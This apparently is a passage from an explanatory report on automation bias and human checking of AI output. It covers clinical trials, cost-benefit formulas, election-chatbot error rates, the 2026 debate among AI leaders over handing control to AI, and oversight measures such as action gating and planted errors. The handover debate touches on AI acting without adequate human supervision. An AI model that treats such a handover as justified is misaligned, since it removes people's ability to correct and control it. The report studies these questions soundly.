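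In the dermatology study, the doctors would have been right more often if they had always adopted CORA's answer. They were right in 608 of their 736 decisions, and would have been right in 644. By departing from CORA's answers, they avoided 31 of its errors but got 67 questions wrong that it had right. The conditions favoured CORA, because the researchers used only questions for which it had found what it judged to be enough evidence, and asked the doctors not to consult anything else.

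Doctors could do better by deferring to CORA selectively. When most of the doctors rating a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. A doctor could accept the first group of answers and investigate the second. But the errors left in the first group would be hard to catch. Doctors who started with the right answer but thought a source supported CORA's wrong one switched to it in 15 of 23 cases.

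Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a similar division of labour for reading X-rays, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team found that 227 radiologists gave an imaging model's output too little weight and were no more accurate on average with its help. His proposal would work only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

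People seem to add more when a task has no single right answer. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a study of texts about end-of-life care. Healthcare professionals gave high marks for medical validity to an estimated 85.4% of AI drafts revised by doctors, 64.6% of texts doctors wrote alone and 53.3% of unrevised AI drafts. The study took place at one centre and measured opinions of the texts, not patient outcomes.

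A clinic can also use the model to check the doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on a study of such a tool, covering 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics. No safety report described the tool's advice actively causing harm. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

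### How accurate an assistant has to be

An assistant can raise average accuracy even if it is often wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If *p* is the share of puzzles on which it is right, access makes no difference on average when

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8

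This gives *p* ≈ 0.36, so access raised average accuracy if the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. The calculation assumes that people use the assistant the same way however accurate it is. The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and people who found that an assistant was usually wrong would probably ask it less often and so lose less accuracy.

The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. The same calculation for the third experiment gives about 31% for people without payment and feedback and 53% for those with both, who solved many more puzzles unaided. An experienced housing officer would likewise need a better chatbot than a new colleague would.

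An assistant that passes this test may still need checking. With one that is right 40% of the time, people would solve about 47% of the puzzles, slightly more than they would alone but still less than half. The test also gives every mistake equal weight, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for prescriptions.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the loss it can be expected to cause:

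*e* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the benefit. The output is wrong with probability *e*, the check detects the error with probability *d*, and stopping it prevents a harm of *H*. The right side is the cost. Every check takes time and money worth *c*, and the checker rejects a correct output with probability *f*, which causes a loss of *B*. The formula assumes that the checker stops every error they detect. If not, *d* has to be multiplied by *s*, the share of detected errors stopped in time.

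Suppose a British pensions office uses a chatbot to draft letters. A wrong letter does £5,000 of harm on average. A check costs £20, finds 60% of errors and never rejects a correct letter. If 2% of letters are wrong, each check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60, so the office should check. If 0.2% are wrong, each check prevents an expected loss of £6, which is less than it costs. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.67%.

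False rejections can reverse the result. If checkers reject 5% of correct letters and each such mistake costs £1,000, then at the 2% error rate false rejections add £49 to the average cost of a check. This brings the total to £69, which is more than the £60 of harm prevented.

The same reasoning applies to the doctors who saw CORA's answers. They ended up right on 31 of the 92 answers it got wrong (*d* ≈ 0.34) and wrong on 67 of the 644 it got right (*f* ≈ 0.10). If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the doctors' time is free, and these rates don't change with the system's accuracy, the doctors' review would improve on CORA's answers only if CORA was wrong more than about 24% of the time. It was wrong 12.5% of the time.

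This is a good argument against letting people overrule an accurate system on their own judgement, but a much weaker one against looking things up. An officer who opens the table of income limits will recognise nearly every wrong limit and reject almost no correct ones, so *d* is close to 1 and *f* is close to 0. Even a very low error rate can justify a check like that if it takes only a minute or two.

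The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the harm. An officer who checks a model's output spends a few minutes of their own time, but it is a family that could lose its home if the output is wrong. An officer who considers only their own time will skip many checks that are worth making, and may sincerely describe this as efficient. A patient deciding whether to read the leaflet in a medicine box has better reason to weigh the effort against the risk, because both fall on the patient.

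### More use, shared errors and permanent harm

Suppose a better model cuts the pensions office's error rate from 2% to 0.2%. The office stops checking, in line with the formula, and uses the chatbot for a hundred times as many letters.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Checked | All | None |
| Wrong letters sent | 8 | 200 |

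The new model makes ten times as many errors in total, and because nobody checks its letters, 25 times as many wrong letters reach people. Stopping the checks was still correct by the formula, since checking every letter would cost £2 million and prevent £600,000 of harm. The office is also serving far more people, who may be better off than if they had received no letter. But its errors now do £1 million of harm a year, up from £40,000, so the office has much more reason to look for their causes, even though each letter is less likely to be wrong.

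Some of those causes will affect many people at once. If 40 housing officers worked from memory, they would make different mistakes, and a family might get the right answer by asking a second officer. If all 40 use the same chatbot and it gets one area's limit wrong, they may all refuse the same kind of family. Asking the model again gives little protection. Wu and colleagues found that results were 2.6 points better on average when a model reviewed another model's medical advice than when it reviewed its own. They suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors.

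Shared errors also make a single check more valuable. If *N* people receive the same wrong answer and whoever finds the error can correct it for all of them, the benefit of the check is *e* × *d* × *N* × *H*. At the pensions office's lower error rate, a £20 check prevents £6 of harm for one recipient but £24 for four. Each user may therefore be right to skip a check that the chatbot's developer or a public authority ought to make for all of them.

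Permanent harm is harder to fit into the formula, which treats a small chance of a great loss like a larger chance of a small one. That is sensible when an office can correct its mistakes and compensate people for them, but less convincing when an error could kill someone, because minutes saved on thousands of other prescriptions do not make up for a death. One could give *H* a very high value in such cases, or require a check regardless of the formula's result. Neither approach determines how much checking is enough, since no hospital can check every decision without limit. Deferring to the model is easier to justify when a decision is reversible, because people can act first and check later, provided somebody checks before it is too late to undo it.

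### Error rates the user can't know

All of this depends on knowing *e* at least roughly. The pensions office only needs to know whether its error rate is above or below 0.67%, but if its checkers find 60% of errors, they would have to check about 750 letters without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. An office could do this as a test before it stops checking. One person using a chatbot for a few letters a week could not, because 750 letters would take years and the developer might replace the model in that time.

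Voters were in this position before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services, conducted for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. The researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on some fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going to the polls on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

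Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. A voter who had happily used one of these services for recipes or emails had no way of knowing this. The services also refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

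Looking up published error rates would not have helped much. Gardner found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all the election questions. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. The two studies covered different questions and partly different chatbots, and they may have counted errors differently. Each figure could be accurate for its own test and still be a poor predictor of whether a chatbot will answer a voter's next question correctly.

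A voter can decide sensibly whether to check a chatbot's answer without knowing the exact error rate. Suppose that checking an official election site takes five minutes and always gives the correct answer, and that 5.9% of chatbot answers would make the voter lose their vote. The check is then worth making for anyone who would rather lose 85 minutes than their vote (5 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 85). Some misled voters would discover the mistake in time. If only one misleading answer in five led to a lost vote, the threshold would rise to about seven hours, and many people would still choose to check. Voters also can't recover a lost vote after the election, and one wrong deadline can mislead many voters in the same state.

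### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public about deferring to AI on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. On this view, if AI could also cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control could be irrational or even unethical.

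Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

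Leaders at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover to AI, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

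Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favours automating many more tasks, but said this may have to slow down or stop in some cases, such as when AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

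The leaders' stated positions are closer than the argument makes them seem, since all three reject handing society over to AI and all their companies sell systems that automate work. The car comparison is strongest for tasks like driving, where people can count crashes and agree that fewer is better. It is much weaker for questions like which families should get public housing first. People disagree about what a good answer would be, and even a system that never made a factual error would have no democratic authority to settle the question.

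Amodei's distinction is useful but can be hard to apply. Drafting a refusal letter is a task, but if every officer in a housing authority sends the drafts unread, the chatbot in practice decides who gets a home, even if nobody there chose to give it that power.

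## Which measures get people to check, and how well they work

A housing authority that doesn't want a chatbot to decide who gets a home has to raise at least one of three rates: how often officers check a wrong letter (*v*), how often they then recognise the error (*d*), and how often they stop the letter in time (*s*). Researchers have tested several measures that could raise the first two. The support for measures that raise *s* comes almost entirely from argument rather than tests.

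### Warnings and training

Many chatbots display a notice that the model can make mistakes and that users should check important information. By itself, this notice raises none of the three rates. The officer still has to find the table of income limits and make time to read it, and can send the letter without doing either, so *v* need not change. The notice can't improve *d*, because it appears under both correct and incorrect answers and so doesn't help the officer tell which letters are wrong. It doesn't hold any letter back, so *s* stays the same.

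Skitka's flight students followed about as many wrong instructions with the word "Verify" on their screens as without it. A notice might still prompt someone to check who otherwise wouldn't have.

Saying how often the system is right may not help much either. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling users about an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 people. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. An overall figure is the same for every case, so users can't learn from it where to be careful, as they can from a record on similar cases. A housing officer would learn much more from "wrong on four of the last ten families in this area" than from "right on 96% of applications".

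Training has a mixed record. A 20-hour course did not protect the 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from flawed advice. Students who took Skitka's lesson on omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions, but still more than two in six. A short lesson on the specific ways chatbots get income limits wrong, such as using another area's figure or last year's, is probably worth an hour of an officer's time, but it is not enough on its own.

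Training and reminders also depend on people knowing when a question is beyond their expertise. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, argue that professionals often don't know this, because a question in a neighbouring field can look familiar. An officer who knows the housing rules well might not notice that a question about a family's pension needs a specialist. Yang and Ma propose giving the chatbot a profile of what its user can judge, so that it adds more cautions in the user's weaker fields. In their pilot, when the profile described a language-technology specialist, the models added cautions to one of 30 computing questions and to all 30 questions on medicine and law. When it described a literary scholar, they added cautions to all 30 computing questions. The pilot tested only the models' behaviour, not whether the cautions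 would change a person's decision.

### Making people think before they accept

Doctors have long used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules that make them exclude an alternative first. These are examples of the cognitive forcing functions mentioned earlier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice and tested three designs:

- **Answer first.** The user sees the case without any advice and records a decision. The software then reveals the AI's suggestion and its explanation, and the user can keep or change the decision.
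- **Delayed advice.** The software displays a message saying that the AI is processing the image, and shows the suggestion 30 seconds later. The user has time to form a view and can compare the advice with it.
- **Advice on request.** The suggestion stays hidden until the user clicks a button. People who have asked for advice may read it more attentively than people who get it automatically.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI got the ingredient right on three-quarters of the meals. Some people worked without it, some saw its advice and explanation immediately, and some used one of the three forcing designs. The table covers the choice of ingredient to remove.

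| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, and they did not differ reliably from one another. But people who had no AI did far better on those meals than people in either group that had it, so forcing people to think undid only part of the harm from the bad advice.

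Forcing designs also barely improved overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that on the other meals people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing design. On these rough figures, a forcing design raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. An office with a more accurate system would have to use forcing selectively, for instance only on refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

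Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly correlational. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Average liking ratings were close, at 3.78 out of 5 for immediate advice and 3.62 for the forcing designs, though people found the forcing designs more complex. Dislike matters more at work than in a 15-minute experiment because workers can look for a way around the design, as most Claude Code users have done with its permission requests.

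The meal task had another advantage over the housing office because the photograph contained the evidence. An officer who must record a decision first, but has no table to hand, will guess. The form should therefore ask for the limit and the year of the table it came from, and hide the chatbot's draft until the officer has entered both, so that a busy officer can't copy the figure from the draft.

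Recording an answer first also lets the employer measure how often people abandon it for the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues call this the switch fraction, and it separates reliance from coincidental agreement. A housing authority could look up the correct limit in the cases where people switched and see whether switching improved their answers.

Forcing functions are harder to design when the output is long. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a deliberate fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and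 a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and those who considered "what if" accepted the most. That difference was reliable, but neither group differed reliably from those who clicked "Proceed". Doing both exercises didn't help either. Yet participants rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, so an employer who asked staff which of the two to use would probably choose the less effective one.

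Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduces overreliance most effectively, but their statistical model gives reason to doubt this. After adjusting for the task and people's traits, the model links that exercise to less accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed". It also rates the tasks with faults as easier, while the raw figures show the opposite, so accuracy may have been coded backwards. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for adding either exercise.

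### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

Forcing functions make people check every answer more carefully. A signal that marks doubtful answers could direct their attention to those answers instead. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in Pakistan, tested such a signal. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

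Half of the design was a general reminder: doctors in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The other half was a score and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models. The registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* sets out the rules for the colours:

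| Light | Average rating from the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the signals provided a benefit that the training had not.

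The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If the signals didn't change scores on the three sound ones, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If green lights also helped doctors accept sound advice, the gain on flawed advice was smaller. The signals could also have made doctors doubt sound advice. If this lowered scores on the sound cases by five points, the gain on the flawed ones was about 20. In a clinic where only 5% of recommendations were flawed, the same signals would then lower average scores by nearly four points. An employer would need separate results for sound and flawed advice before adopting the signals.

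The combined result also doesn't show which half of the design worked. Wang's findings suggest that the lights accounted for most of the effect and the general accuracy figure for little of it. But case-by-case signals don't always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, displaying an automated system's confidence didn't improve accuracy, speed or workload. The paper suggests that such signals may be more useful to people who are also doing another task and feel they have less time to verify the advice, which would describe many doctors and housing officers.

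### When the signal itself is wrong

A traffic light that shows red for a sound recommendation wastes time and may lead the doctor to reject it. Showing green for a flawed recommendation is worse, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues described earlier, shading meant to mark doubtful words made people agree with wrong answers more often.

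As a hypothetical example, suppose doctors recognise 50% of flawed recommendations without the light, 80% when it is red and 20% when it is green. The light then helps them catch more errors only if it turns red for more than half of the flawed recommendations. If it turns red for 40% of them, doctors catch 44%, fewer than the 50% they would catch without it.

The errors in the trial were probably easier for the light to flag than errors in a hospital would be. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which also generated the recommendations. It has a fair chance of giving a low rating to an error that researchers inserted, because it did not make that error itself. But it may well rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may share them.

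Averaging can also hide a low rating that is correct. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the models rated a recommendation 100%, 100% and 75%, the average would be about 92% and the light would be orange. The third rating would have to fall below 70% to turn the light red. A hospital could use the lowest rating instead of the average, but that would cause more false alarms.

### Evidence from outside the chatbot

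Asking a chatbot to check its own answer has the same weakness, and it is worse. If a model never learned the right income limit, it will still lack that information when asked again. In Feng's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated another state's limit. If the check happens in the same conversation, the model's input also includes its first answer, and it may simply justify that answer. A self-check is more useful if the model has to retrieve something new, such as the current table, but the check then relies on the table rather than on what the model learned.

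Links to sources helped people in the Theta experiment mainly when they opened them. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, went further and built a tool that shows researchers in food science the evidence it has found before it reveals the chatbot's answer. It also lets them correct that evidence and generate a new answer. The tool separates three ways an answer can go wrong, all of which apply to a refusal letter:

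- The letter misstates the table the chatbot found.
- The chatbot found a table for another area.
- The table itself is out of date.

An officer who compares the letter with the chatbot's source will catch only the first kind of error. To catch the others, the officer has to check which area and year the table covers. Lee and colleagues watched six people with food-science experience use the tool. The participants inspected evidence before the reveal and traced faults back to their origin. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. It did show that users can't verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge, a limit that no display can remove.

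A second reviewer can supply some of the missing knowledge. If two officers each catch 60% of wrong letters and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. The second officer adds much less if both use the same outdated table. Two officers can even do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the other. If each then catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%.

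Skitka's experiment gives some reason for concern, since a second crew member made no reliable difference. To keep the two judgements separate, the second officer should see the family's file but not the chatbot's letter or the first officer's decision. Reviewing the file takes longer than countersigning a letter, so an office would probably reserve this check for refusals that could leave a family homeless.

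### Stopping the error in time

In most of these experiments, a participant who recognised an error could simply give another answer, so the results provide almost no evidence about *s*. At work, an officer may recognise the error too late or lack the power to act on it.

Making an action reversible gives people more time to correct mistakes. For example, a housing authority could treat a refusal as provisional for two weeks and hold the family's place on the waiting list, so the family would keep its place if someone corrected the decision within that time. Reversibility doesn't help with errors that nobody finds, and it can lead people to check less because they expect to be able to fix things later.

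A delay works in a similar way. If a supervisor reviews a sample of letters every evening and the office posts them the next morning, the supervisor can still stop a wrong one, rather than only discovering the harm after it was sent. But a delay helps only if somebody checks the letters before they go out, and a long one would harm families who need housing urgently. The office could send approvals at once and hold back only refusals.

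Mitchell and colleagues propose action gating for AI agents, in which the agent must stop before a consequential step until a person has explicitly verified it. The agent could also offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. The proposal combines this with limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people are not constantly asked about trivial steps.

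These measures don't work if the reviewer isn't allowed to reject the output. An officer needs the authority to withhold a letter without a supervisor's permission, and a withheld letter must not count against the officer's targets. The officer also needs somewhere to send the case, such as to a colleague who knows the rules. Otherwise the officer must either send a doubtful letter or leave a family without an answer.

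### Measures for the whole organisation

Mitchell and colleagues also list measures that don't depend on how alert a reviewer feels when approving something. They base most of these measures on earlier research into automation, but argue for them without testing them in the paper.

| Measure | How it works | What it should improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Managers insert known mistakes and see whether reviewers catch them | Measures *v* × *d* | Used in experiments to expose weak review; unproven as a way to improve it |
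| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | *v* and *d* | Proposed |
| Rotation | Reviewers switch between tasks, or between work with and without AI | *v* and *d* | Proposed |
| Practice without AI | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves | *d* | Proposed |
| Separate roles | The reviewer gains nothing if the output is approved | *v* and *s* | Proposed |

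Planted errors are the most useful of these measures to start with, because without them an office can't tell how many mistakes its reviewers miss. A precise estimate takes a fairly large number of planted errors. If an office plants 20 wrong letters and officers catch five, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. With 200 planted and 50 caught, the range narrows to about 19% to 32%. The method therefore suits a whole office better than a single officer. If the office also logs whether officers opened the table, it can tell whether they miss errors because they don't check (*v*) or because they check and don't notice (*d*).

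Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for performance ratings. Officers who fear a bad rating could start rejecting anything that looks like a test. The office must also make sure no planted letter reaches a family.

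Batch review appeals to people who are tired of approving each small step. It also lets them see related changes together, which helps when one change makes sense only in light of another. But a large batch is easy to skim, and an agent that finishes the work before anyone looks may already have done something permanent. Batches should therefore be small and contain only actions that the reviewer can still undo.

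Rotating tasks and practising without AI address different problems. Moving an officer to the front desk after two hours of letters may restore attention, but it won't teach anyone how to work out eligibility. Deciding one application in ten by hand might teach that skill, and it would also give the authority decisions it could compare with the chatbot's. The drop in polyp detection among Polish doctors is a reason to try this, though nobody has shown that regular practice would have prevented it.

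Separating roles is the hardest measure to arrange in a small office. The housing officer has the role conflict described earlier, because every check slows the officer's own work. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval and removing targets that reward volume. Where one person has to do both jobs, the authority can at least count careful refusals to approve as work done. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback, but an office can give such feedback only on cases where it knows the right answer, such as planted letters.

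### What the housing office could do

The authority doesn't need all of these measures. Its most damaging known error is a wrong income limit in a refusal, and ordinary software can catch that without anyone's attention. A few changes would cover most of the risk:

1. Before the chatbot drafts a refusal, the officer enters the family's area, household size and income, and copies the limit from the official table.
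2. A simple program compares the officer's figure and the one in the draft with the authority's current table. It blocks the letter if any of them differ.
3. The office posts refusals the next working day, and any officer can hold one back without a penalty.
4. Each month, a supervisor plants some wrong letters, including some with errors other than the limit, and removes them before posting.
5. Officers decide one application in ten without the chatbot.

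An officer who handles 15 refusals a day and needs three minutes to look up each limit would spend 45 minutes on the first step, while checking every letter in full would take most of the day. The second step is what Mitchell and colleagues call an automated pre-check, a test of something that needs no judgement. Unlike a second chatbot, a program that compares numbers doesn't share the first chatbot's mistakes.

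Suppose 80 of every 100 wrong refusals contain a wrong limit and the other 20 contain some other error, such as a miscounted household. If the comparison stops 98% of the letters with a wrong limit, it stops about 78. If officers check half of the other 20, recognise 60% of the errors and stop 95% of those, they stop about six more. The office then stops about 84 of the 100 wrong refusals, compared with about one under blind trust. These numbers are invented, and the authority would have to replace them with results from its planted letters.

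Of the 16 errors that still get through, 14 don't involve the income limit. Officers may check less carefully for such errors once a program has approved the figure, just as a green light can reassure a doctor. The screen should therefore display "income limit matches the table" rather than "letter checked". If the planted letters show that officers miss most of the other errors, the authority could pay for a second officer to read the files behind those refusals.
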